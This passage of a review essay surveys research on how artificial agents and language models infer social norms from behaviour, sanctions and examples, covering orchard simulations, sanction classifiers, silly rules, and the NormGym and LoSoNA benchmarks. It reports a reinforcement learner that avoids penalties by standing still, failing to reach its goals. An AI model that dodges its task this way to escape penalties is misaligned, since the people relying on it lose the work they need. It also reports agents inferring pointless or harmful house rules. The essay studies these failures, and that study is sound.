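Other false norms were real mistakes. In some runs the newcomer learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. No agent followed such a norm. The river never got that dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it.

The update rule suggests how this can happen. An agent that expected to be stuck at 55% dirt would have a reason to clean the river before it got that dirty. Regular cleaning is therefore more likely if the ban exists, so the newcomer's belief in the ban can rise each time it sees the cleaner at work. The cleaner was complying with its obligation to clean at 30%, but the newcomer judges the ban as if it were the only possible norm, so it doesn't consider that the obligation already explains the cleaning.

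The paper's definition of a norm makes the problem worse. It counts a norm as in force if the agents comply with it on nearly every step. An agent can break the ban only by moving while the river is more than 55% dirty, so if the river never gets that dirty, everyone complies on every step. The newcomer was therefore right by this definition. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agents would stand still if the river did get that dirty, or whether anyone would object if they moved.

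This confuses the two ways of treating a group. An environment model would represent the same regularity as a prediction that the river will rarely be more than 55% dirty, which is correct and doesn't restrict what the newcomer may do. The newcomer instead adds the regularity to its objective as a ban, with the same penalty for breaking it as a real norm. A care robot could make the same mistake if it noticed that nobody ever walks through the common room in the dark, when the reason is that the staff always turn on the lights. As with the wet lawn, watching for longer wouldn't correct the mistake. A robot that inferred a ban on walking in the dark would behave normally for months and then stand still during a power cut, when residents might need it most.

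### Welfare and new generations

Groups that followed all five norms earned more in total than groups that followed none, and far fewer of their apple fields dried out. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. Without an obligation to clean, an agent that does so bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else. The ban on picking apples where few remain had little effect, perhaps because the agents gave up about as many apples at first as the ban saved for later. These results show that good norms can help a group, but not that learning norms helps, because three of the four agents knew the norms from the start and the researchers had chosen norms that suited the orchard.

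Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms could outlast the agents that first held them. Six agents shared the orchard, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the beginning. When an agent died, it was replaced by a novice in the same role, who began with a 5% belief in each candidate norm. The ban on picking sparse apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. The agents that had known the obligations gradually stopped believing in them too.

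Part of the explanation is that everybody demonstrates a prohibition, whereas only agents in the right role demonstrate an obligation. A novice cleaner could learn the ban from five agents, but the obligation from only one other cleaner. The agents also used sampling in this experiment, with a new draw every 10 steps. If an agent is 80% sure of an obligation that takes 25 steps to fulfil, it has to draw the obligation three times in a row, which happens only about half the time. Otherwise it goes back to collecting apples before it finishes. The others then see it fail, so they become less sure of the obligation and give up more often.

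Obligations may therefore not be inherently fragile. People don't reconsider every few minutes whether they have a duty to finish what they are doing. An agent that kept an obligation until fulfilling it might well have passed the obligation on, though a novice cleaner would still have had only one teacher.

### How a mistake becomes a norm

In the last experiment, three novices shared the orchard, and none of them knew any norms. Each started with a 5% belief in each of the 68 candidates and sampled which norms to follow from those beliefs, so at first it followed three or four random norms at a time. Each novice assumed that the others already knew the norms, so it treated their random choices as evidence. The novices' average belief in a few of the candidates rose gradually, and eventually all three agreed on them.

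The assumption of shared normativity was false when these runs started, but the agents helped make it true by acting on it. This result is attractive because it shows that a group can settle on common norms without a leader, discussion or punishments. But the process doesn't favour good norms. The most common norms included a useful one, that egalitarians should clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, but also bans on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty and on moving while facing east. Researchers call norms with no useful function *silly rules*, though the ban on moving east is harmful to an agent whose apples lie in that direction.

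Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan blame the violation costs, which make agents comply with any norm they believe in, useful or not. In their theory, a *normative equilibrium* is a situation in which all agents hold almost the same beliefs about the norms, mostly comply with them, and have no incentive to change their behaviour. If the violation costs are high enough, any set of norms can be stable once everyone believes in it strongly enough. They expect that agents who were more strategic about which norms to follow would settle on better ones.

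The ban on moving when the river is very dirty appears in both experiments. A newcomer who infers it among experienced agents is mistaken about what they do, but among novices it becomes a norm that all of them believe in and are motivated to follow. A designer who fills a building with robots that learn this way could end up with house rules that no person wanted, and a robot that joined later would be correct to infer that the group follows them.

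People don't always start from the same norms. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) reports what happens when partners have learned different ones. Its 1,348 participants played a parking game in pairs. In each round, each player chose one of six coloured spots without seeing the other's choice. They paid a high price if they chose the same spot but got a discount if they chose different spots of the same colour. Each participant had first learned one of three procedures for dividing up the spots, such as taking turns to have the cheapest one.

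When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't talk, they often coordinated by simplifying them. Some pairs dropped the turn-taking, so one player always got the better spot. When partners could talk halfway through the game, the original procedures survived much better, even in pairs that had started with different ones. An agent that assumes shared normativity would have no reason to start that conversation, because it would expect its partner to follow the same procedure already.

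### Attempts to remove the false norms

The difficulty of telling habits from norms was apparent before the orchard experiments. When Tan and Ong modelled norm inference in 2019, they excluded *descriptive norms*, which are regularities in what people do, because an observer can learn these directly. They focused on *injunctive norms*, which prescribe or forbid something, and treated how people get from one to the other as a separate question. The newcomer in the orchard has to infer injunctive norms from behaviour alone.

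Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest first judging each norm separately, then combining the results into beliefs about whole sets of norms. This should remove many of the repetitions. It might also remove the ban on moving, if the learner could then see that the cleaner's obligation was enough to explain the clean river. It would not help a robot whose candidate norms left out the real explanation, such as a duty to turn on the lights.

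In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) addressed the false norms by letting agents try them out. The researchers wanted to use the Bayesian method in medicine, where learning a pointless rule could be dangerous. Their simulated doctors work in a vertigo clinic with two real protocols, which require them to use the three most common diagnostic tests and to attend a teaching session every 31 steps. Each experiment also included six made-up rules, such as using a particular test on every tenth step. The agents updated their beliefs about each rule separately, as in the orchard, but every 100 steps they also followed the rules they believed in and adjusted their beliefs according to how well this worked. After 5,000 steps, the average belief was 0.87 and 0.80 for the two real protocols and no higher than 0.30 for any of the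 made-up rules.

This is a much cleaner separation than the newcomer managed in the orchard, but the agents could tell from their rewards which rules were real. They gained a point for complying with a real protocol and lost one or three points for breaking one. A newcomer in the orchard gets no such signal. Li, Petruchik and colleagues describe this feedback as external regulation and acknowledge that agents still need a way to infer the right protocols without it.

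Checking whether a rule works is also slightly different from checking whether a group follows it. In a clinic the two checks should mostly agree, because protocols exist to help patients, but elsewhere they often don't. A care home may expect staff to wear a certain colour on Fridays, and a robot that tested this rule would find that it has no effect on anybody's health. If the robot then discarded the rule as useless, it would make the opposite mistake from the newcomer in the orchard.

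A robot could also ask. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods for identifying norms. Some confirm a suspected norm through interaction with other agents, and others use queries to test whether it exists. For the ban on walking in the dark, the robot would learn more from asking a nurse one question than from months of watching. It would still have to choose which suspected norms to ask about, because few nurses would answer 68 questions.

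Language models that join a group can make a similar mistake. Wynn and colleagues found that these models copy members' personal quirks along with the group's norm. The researchers propose asking whether the group would still have sanctioned a response if it had lacked a particular behaviour. Nobody could run that test in the orchard, because agents saw no reaction to either a broken norm or a harmless habit.

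## Learning rules from public punishment

The newcomer in the orchard had to infer norms from behaviour alone, because nobody there reacted to a violation. Real groups do react, and an agent can learn from their reactions without having any concept of a norm. The simplest such learner treats everyone else as part of its environment and gradually learns, by trial and error, to do whatever earns it more reward. If crossing in front of the television usually gets it scolded, and the scolding slows it down, it will cross less often.

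### An environment that keeps changing

This works well while the others behave consistently. But *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that if they are learning too, the learner's environment keeps changing even though the physical world stays the same. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, or the moving target problem.

Suppose two agents share an apple tree. Picking an apple now is worth 1 point. Leaving it to seed more apples is worth 3 points later, but only if the other agent leaves it too. If the other agent leaves the apple 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2.4 points on average. If the other agent then learns to pick early and leaves the apple only 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 points. Picking is now better for the first agent, even though neither the tree nor the first agent's policy has changed. When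 the first agent switches to picking at once, waiting becomes less attractive for the other agent as well.

More data does not necessarily help. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that the shift comes from the other agents' structured learning, not from random noise that a learner could average out. An agent that weighted old and new observations equally might value waiting at 1.5 points and keep losing apples. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that the standard convergence guarantees for a single learner no longer hold. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier survey, says that learners that ignore the problem can still perform acceptably in practice.

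Shared resources are one of the harder cases. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated commons typically start by exploring and harvesting inefficiently. Then they get good at harvesting, strip the resource and fight over what is left. They settle into a more sustainable pattern only later. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) concludes from earlier experiments that self-interested learners need some extra mechanism, such as punishment or reputation, to get past the overharvesting phase.

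### A classifier trained on punishments

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the moving-target problem gets worse the less agents know about each other's policies. But competing companies may not want to share their agents' policies or rewards, and people can't publish theirs. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) therefore let agents share only who punished whom and in what situation. They compare this to a database in which human drivers and self-driving cars record every honk.

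The simulated agents punish each other with a short-range beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second hit follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is out of the game for a while. Whenever one agent has another in range, it can fire, which counts as disapproval, or hold fire, which counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions, including what the potential punisher saw just beforehand.

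Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, Ψ, a neural network that takes in a view c and estimates how likely the group is to punish what it shows. Training minimises

L = −(1/M) Σ [z · log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c))]

where M is the number of records and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it held fire. L is low when the classifier gives high probabilities to the punishments that happened and low probabilities to those that didn't. The classifier sees only a single image, so an offence has to leave a visible trace. In these games, an agent's colour shows what it has recently been doing, much as chocolate on a child's face shows who ate the biscuits.

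The training gives punishments and non-punishments equal total weight, even though agents hold fire much more often than they fire. Suppose half the agents in range are grey, and the group fires at 10% of grey agents and 1% of coloured ones. The classifier would then output about 0.66 for grey agents and 0.15 for coloured ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would class grey agents as offenders even though nine out of ten go unpunished.

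The verdict then enters the agent's reward:

- +α if it punishes someone and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes someone and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish

In the main experiments β was twice α, so an agent lost twice as much by punishing someone the group would not punish as it gained by punishing an offender.

None of these terms rewards compliance, so an agent follows the group's rule only to avoid punishment. It therefore treats the norm as part of its objective when judging others, but as a prediction about the environment when choosing its own actions. A care robot built this way would scold residents for walking in front of the television, but might still walk there itself when it was unlikely to be scolded.

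### Berries and pollution

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 places for red, green or blue berries. Berries of a colour grow faster the more of the field that colour fills, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. So the agents have to agree on a colour even though their tastes differ. They also have to get each other to plant, since everyone would rather eat. Planting turns an agent the colour of its berries and eating tends to turn it grey, so the others can see who is free-riding.

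The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind, but cleaning both equally achieves nothing.

The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm and could fire the same beam, but had no classifier and no extra reward for punishing. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with the classifier earned more on average, even after Vinitsky and colleagues subtracted what the agents lost by being punished. In the berry game, the leading colour filled more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier fired about as often as the baseline agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the benefit must have come from choosing different targets.

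*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises research on groups of language models for treating shared behaviour as proof of a norm without measuring what the agents expect of each other. Vinitsky and colleagues have better evidence of a norm than most, because each agent's classifier records what that agent expects the group to punish. They also checked that agents who departed from the group's pattern were more likely to be punished.

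In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves had fewer examples to learn from. They still beat the baseline but did worse than agents with the full public record of punishments.

Once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier receives no new examples of its punishment and may stop recognising it. The researchers therefore stopped training the classifiers partway through. In runs where training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell back. The researchers could not establish whether forgetting caused the fall. Another possibility is that agents were still hitting cooperators by accident and the classifiers learned to recommend hitting them. Stopping the training preserves a good rule but also prevents the classifier from learning a new one.

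### Groups that settled on blue

Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, a colour that none of the agents prefers. A blue field gives every agent 1 point per berry. A red field gives half of them 2 points and the rest 1, an average of 1.5, so a group that chooses blue earns about a third less than it could. Each agent earns as much from a blue field as from a field of the rival colour, but less than from a field of the colour it prefers. Blue is still better than an even mix of colours, because the field produces many more berries.

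Groups settled on blue because the classifier learns from whatever the agents happen to punish early in training. If several agents plant blue at first and fire at free-riders, the classifiers learn to predict that blue agents won't be punished, and each agent then has a reason to plant blue and to punish those who don't. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. They admit that they can't fully explain how groups choose a rule, and that in some games the method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair rules. They consider this an advantage in a model of human societies, since real norms can be harmful too, but it is much less desirable in a robot that has to work among people. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) has since begun to develop an evolutionary theory of norms for learning agents like these.

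### What trivial rules reveal about important ones

A rule can also be useless in itself and still help the group that enforces it. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) contrasts these silly rules with important ones, where one agent's compliance directly benefits others. Its example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that used inverse reinforcement learning to work out what makes an arrow fly might skip the smoke and use any feathers it found. The villagers' reaction to a violation is better evidence of a rule than the arrows are. When one man used brightly coloured feathers and made his arrows far too long, people mocked him,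 and he did not socialise with the rest of the village.

The paper's model shows why a group might benefit from such rules. Each of its 100 members either always punishes violations or never does. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim of an outsider who could break a rule, and another member is a bystander. The outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher, and signalling this slightly lowers a punisher's score. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Members don't know how many punishers the group contains, and they can leave permanently if they expect to lose by staying.

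A member estimates the share of punishers as

p = α / (α + β)

where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers it has met, added to starting values that represent its earlier beliefs. (They have nothing to do with the α and β in the classifier's reward.) Suppose 60% of the group are punishers. A member who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 has the right estimate and holds it firmly, so meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 59%. Now suppose some shock undermines that confidence and leaves the member with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but one non-punisher lowers it to 40%, at which point the member expects to lose by staying. A few unlucky encounters can therefore break up a group that still works.

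Silly rules let members learn who punishes violations without putting their own points at risk. The simulations added interactions about silly rules to the important ones instead of replacing any. If nine out of ten interactions concern silly rules, a member meets ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise have met one. After a shock to members' beliefs, about 75% of groups with many silly rules survived for the whole simulation, keeping about 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members. When punishers really had become a minority of 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was also an advantage because members were losing points by staying.

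The benefit depends on punishers losing little by enforcing the rules. Suppose a punisher loses 0.02 points per signal and 95% of interactions concern silly rules. The punisher could then lose up to 0.4 points through signalling for every important interaction, in which a victim expects to gain only 0.2. In simulations where members already had a firm and accurate estimate, silly rules gave them no useful information, and the groups with the most silly rules were the most likely to collapse as the points lost per signal increased.

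The benefit also depends on people who enforce trivial rules enforcing important ones too, which the simulations assume but don't test. In a care home, a supervisor who complains about the wrong colour on a Friday may say nothing when a colleague ignores a call bell. Enforcement of the colour rule is less useful for predicting enforcement of important rules when the two are only weakly correlated.

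When enforcement of pointless rules does go together with enforcement of important ones, an agent that filters out the pointless rules discards most of its evidence. Suppose a robot wants to know whether staff would step in if somebody took a resident's belongings. It may never see this happen, but it sees ten people wear the wrong colour, and colleagues object to eight of them. If the robot started with α = 1 and β = 1, counting these cases raises its estimate from 50% to 75%. If it ignores the colour rule because it doesn't affect anyone's health, its estimate stays at 50%.

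The robot should still distinguish silly rules from other rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that can't do this will predict that dress codes vary as little from place to place as speeding rules. In an emergency, it might also compromise on both kinds of rule equally, when it should give up the silly ones first. They leave open what happens to people when many machines join a group and ignore its silly rules. For instance, if self-driving cars don't react to minor discourtesies, human drivers may have fewer chances to see whether others still care about the rules of the road.

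### A harmless taboo that helped

In a later experiment, silly rules helped for a different reason. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put eight agents at a time in a world with many kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the berries it ate from then on were worth only 1 point each. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it had little chance of working out which one had caused the drop.

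The researchers compared populations under three sets of rules. The first set had no taboos. The second made eating the poisonous berry taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate one change colour. The third made a harmless berry taboo as well. A punished agent lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if the target had broken a taboo and lost 20 otherwise.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, because punishment could then follow soon after they ate it. Populations with a second, pointless taboo did better still in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo against 15 with two. Those with two earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

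The second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skills whichever berry it ate, but an agent has to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. The agents became good at punishing before they learned to comply. To check this, the researchers took agents out of the group at different stages of training and put each one in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

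This benefit differs from the one in *Legible Normativity*, where the agents know how to punish and need to find out who will. The experiment is also limited evidence about pointless rules. The lead was temporary, and a second useful taboo would presumably have given the agents the same practice without making them give up a harmless food. The experimenters chose the taboos, marked every offender correctly and rewarded agents well for punishing, so the experiment can't show how a group would come to have pointless rules.

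### What a sanction adds to behaviour

A sanction gives an agent evidence that a rule exists and, if the sanction hurts, a reason to follow the rule. The evidence can settle questions that behaviour alone leaves open. For instance, seeing people walk round a possibly wet lawn left the probability of a norm at about 5%. Suppose a delivery robot then crosses the lawn and a passer-by scolds it. If passers-by scold 30% of those who break a rule, but only 1% of those who cross a lawn that has no rule, the scolding multiplies the odds of a rule by 30 and raises its probability to about 61%. If nobody scolds the robot, the probability falls only to 3.6%.

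The motive does not depend on understanding the evidence. Köster's agents had no concept of a taboo and avoided the poisonous berry anyway.

Sanctions are often rare, and their absence is hard to interpret. When people follow a rule well, there is little to punish. Li and colleagues made sure that at least one established member broke the norm in every *NormGym* learning session, so that the newcomer would have something to learn from, but a robot in a real care home can't count on seeing a violation. Groups also differ in how readily they punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the term *metanorms* for the informal rules about enforcement, which vary a good deal between societies. A robot that moves from a care home where people openly rebuke each other to one where they rarely do could wrongly infer that the second home permits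 behaviour it actually disapproves of.

Delay makes a penalty harder to learn from. In Köster's populations without taboos, the poison penalised agents that ate the berry, but too late for them to connect the two. A trial-and-error learner might learn just as little from a complaint made to the robot's manufacturer a week after the event.

Some punishments have nothing to do with a rule. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, agents also fired at rivals to get at their food, and the classifier counted every hit as disapproval. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is a simple reaction to something unfamiliar, which people tend to find unpleasant, and cites evidence that angry people punish more than happy ones. A robot is unfamiliar to most people. If passers-by would scold it 20% of the time for crossing a lawn even when no rule forbids it, a scolding raises the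 probability that there is a rule from 5% to only about 7%. The robot would learn more by watching whether anyone scolds a person who crosses.

Finally, a sanction may not identify the offence. Wynn and colleagues studied a language model that joins a debate whose members answer "No response." whenever it breaks their hidden norm. Remembering past debates helped the model little. One add-on they tested looks for differences between messages that follow the norm and messages that the group rejected. Attending to sanctions in this way reduced the copying of harmless quirks but did not stop it.

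Explaining the punishment would help, and explanations seem to help people too. *Punish and Voice* compares punishment, messages, and both together in a game where players contribute to a common fund, and reports that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a statement of the norm. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents that share a resource propose norms in plain language and vote on them, so they don't have to infer the rule from the penalty.

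Stated rules can conflict, though, and sanctions can show which ones a community enforces. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes language-model agents that hear from several rule-giving institutions, only one of which the community follows. An agent with an extra component for tracking the community's criticism learned to disobey an institution that the other agents ignored, provided there were enough of those agents to observe. In a care home, a robot using the same approach might learn to follow the head nurse rather than an old poster by the door.

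Public punishment, even when clear and immediate, helps only learners that pay attention when others are punished. In *NormGym*, the language models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one session, a model believed that moving close to a member of another social group was forbidden. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after it was punished itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a combination of that and their own mistakes. A care robot that learned as these models do would have to break most of the house rules to learn them.

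## Language models among people with familiar and unfamiliar norms

A care robot that runs on a language model would start with some knowledge of people, because the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of which describes how people behave and how others react. It may know, for example, that people shouldn't shout in a library. But it would not have learned from any text that the residents of one particular home queue for snacks along the left-hand wall.

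### Norms in the training text

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well models know ordinary American norms. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as singing on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

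GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average rating by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants had larger average errors. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded GPT-4.5's estimates, and it was still more accurate than 553 participants. After rounding, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 96% of participants.

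The models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own, so this doesn't show that the models understand norms better than people do. Suppose half of all people rate whistling on a bus at 3 and the other half at 7. The average is 5, so everyone misses it by 2 points, even people who know exactly how opinion divides, while a model that answers 5 makes no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they mostly report what they think the shared norm is, and much less their personal preference. That is plausible, but they agree that a better test would ask people to predict the average too.

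When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others also tended to err in the same direction, so averaging several models would not remove these errors. People rated reading in church about 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, whereas people rated it 4, perhaps because it is the least disruptive way to talk during a film.

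### Predicting a particular person

A robot that plans around the people in a room needs to predict what each of them will do, not only what the public approves of. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gathered unusually rich information for such predictions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played games for money. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) then received one person's information and predicted that person's answers to other questions.

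The table gives the share of answers each method got right on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

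Demographic details such as age, gender and race hardly helped. Together, the interview and survey closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of choosing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. Park and colleagues also raised accuracy to 75.2% by training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions.

These percentages differ from a figure that researchers often quote from the study's earlier version. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, reports that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves two weeks later. That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. On the same scale, the new result would be about 92%, but always choosing the most common answer would score about 75%, so a high ratio can come mostly from knowing what people in general say.

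Richer information did not help in the games, where participants made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 in predicting people's choices. Predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most money, and did so more often than people. A robot's environment model has to predict actions, so this result matters more to its designers than the encouraging survey results.

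Later work has found a similar weakness. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, studied "digital twins", simulations of specific people built from their earlier answers. One set of twins, built from more than 500 answers per person, had predicted 71.7% of held-back responses correctly. When Wang and colleagues used these twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Shuffling the predictions among participants would leave the average unchanged, so a correct average can't show that any prediction belongs to the right person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested made nearly the same predictions for everyone, and still had a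 low average error because most people are not far from average.

How much this matters depends on the robot's task. A good estimate of how many residents want tea is enough for deciding how many cups to put on the trolley, but handing out the cups requires knowing which residents want it.

### Are norms easier to predict than people?

GPT-4.5's victory over all 555 participants and the 72.8% for individuals don't show that norms are much easier to predict, because the first result measures distance from an average on a ten-point scale and the second counts exact matches with one person's answers. The studies also used different models and asked about different things. Averages are easier targets in any case, because the quirks and careless answers of about 40 raters largely cancel out, while one person's inconsistency makes their answers harder to predict. A direct comparison would ask one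 model to predict both the average rating and a particular participant's rating for the same scenarios.

The studies allow a rough comparison of how much evidence the models needed. The models that estimated norms were given no information about the participants except that they were American. The simulations of individuals needed new information about each person before they did noticeably better than always predicting the most common answer. In a home with 40 residents, two-hour interviews would take 80 hours. Shorter interviews might be enough, since Park and colleagues found that a random fifth of each interview still gave an accuracy of 67.1%, but these would take about 16 hours in total. For norms shared across a country, most of the inference has already happened during a language model's training. This advantage disappears when a norm belongs to one group and contradicts what the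 model would predict.

### Local norms shown by example

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested models on norms that vary between groups of friends or colleagues, using 38 group chats written so that the members follow an unstated norm. In one kind of group, people respond to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The model reads the chat and writes the next message, and another model judges whether that message follows the norm. Nobody in the chat punishes a violation, so the model has to learn the norm from the examples alone.

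When the researchers asked only for the next message, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the chats and most other models in fewer than 37%. When they added that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, Fable 5's rate rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. Gemini's score is somewhat less reliable because the same model was also the judge. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5's score and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's.

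The hint didn't say what the norm was, so Fable 5 must have been able to infer many of these norms from the chat. Without the hint, it still often answered like a polite assistant. A test that measures only what a model does may therefore underestimate what it can infer. The norms in these chats are also easier to guess than some others would be. A group that prefers practical advice to sympathy is unusual, but plenty of text describes such people.

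### Fifty arbitrary rules

Li and colleagues designed *NormGym* to measure *normative competence*, the ability to find out from interaction what a group enforces and to adjust to it. They wanted training text to be of little use, so they wrote 50 arbitrary norms, examples of the "silly rules" studied in earlier experiments. Twelve concern access, such as leaving only by the left door. Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen require a queue of a particular shape, such as a zigzag. The other eleven allocate doors, seats or space, for example by giving each of three groups its own exit.

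A newcomer enters a café on a grid, among five to nine other agents, and must reach a place such as the counter or a chair and then leave. At each step it can move in one of four directions or wait. A move that the hidden norm forbids still succeeds, but a red cross appears on the agent that made it. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for a violation, as much as it can earn from both goals together, so it never gains by breaking the norm when a permitted route to the same goals exists. A newcomer that keeps breaking the norm has probably failed to work it out or apply it.

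The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each step, the model writes down its best guess at the norm. The last guess then stays fixed during six tests, three in the same café and three in a new setting such as a bank or library. Li and colleagues arranged each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by luck while heading straight for its goals. Their main measure, *joint success*, is the share of tests in which the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm. The table shows the results in the café.

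| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Queues | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm stated | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

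The tasks were easy for the best models. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals, and its joint success fell only slightly, to 51.3%, in new settings. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when the researchers described the norm to it, so most of its failures came from not inferring the norm. The improvement was largest for queues, where it could follow a shape that was described to it but rarely inferred one.

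The human result of 88% is less impressive than it looks because it counts only the best person on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each one. The result shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how an average person would do. Each model had only one learning session per norm.

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners, which had no language and learned only from points. They trained a separate learner for each norm, for a million steps. With no penalties for violations or collisions, the simpler of their two designs always reached its goals in the café but complied with the norm in only 6.7% of tests. With penalties, joint success rose only to 8%, and the learner achieved just 10.7% of its goals. It spent more than half of its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests it never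 moved. A learner can reliably avoid penalties by standing still, without knowing what they are for, just as a care robot could avoid walking in front of the television by never bringing anyone tea.

### Which evidence the models used

The stronger models' guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models went on breaking norms and being penalised. The guesses improved mainly after the newcomer's own violations. In the session with the 173 contrary moves, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol held its false belief for 56 steps, while other agents made about three moves per step that contradicted that belief. One unpunished move should have been enough to show that the belief was false, because every violation in *NormGym* draws a penalty.

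The models may have neglected other agents partly because of how the researchers presented the evidence. In the prompts that Li and colleagues print, a penalty for another agent appears only as a red cross in the current picture. The model's memory of the last ten steps lists where the others stood, but not whether anyone penalised them. The newcomer's own penalties also appear in words, and the prompt keeps up to five older ones after they drop out of the ten-step memory. Overlooking three counterexamples per step was still a failure by GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model with a written record of everyone's penalties might learn more from others.

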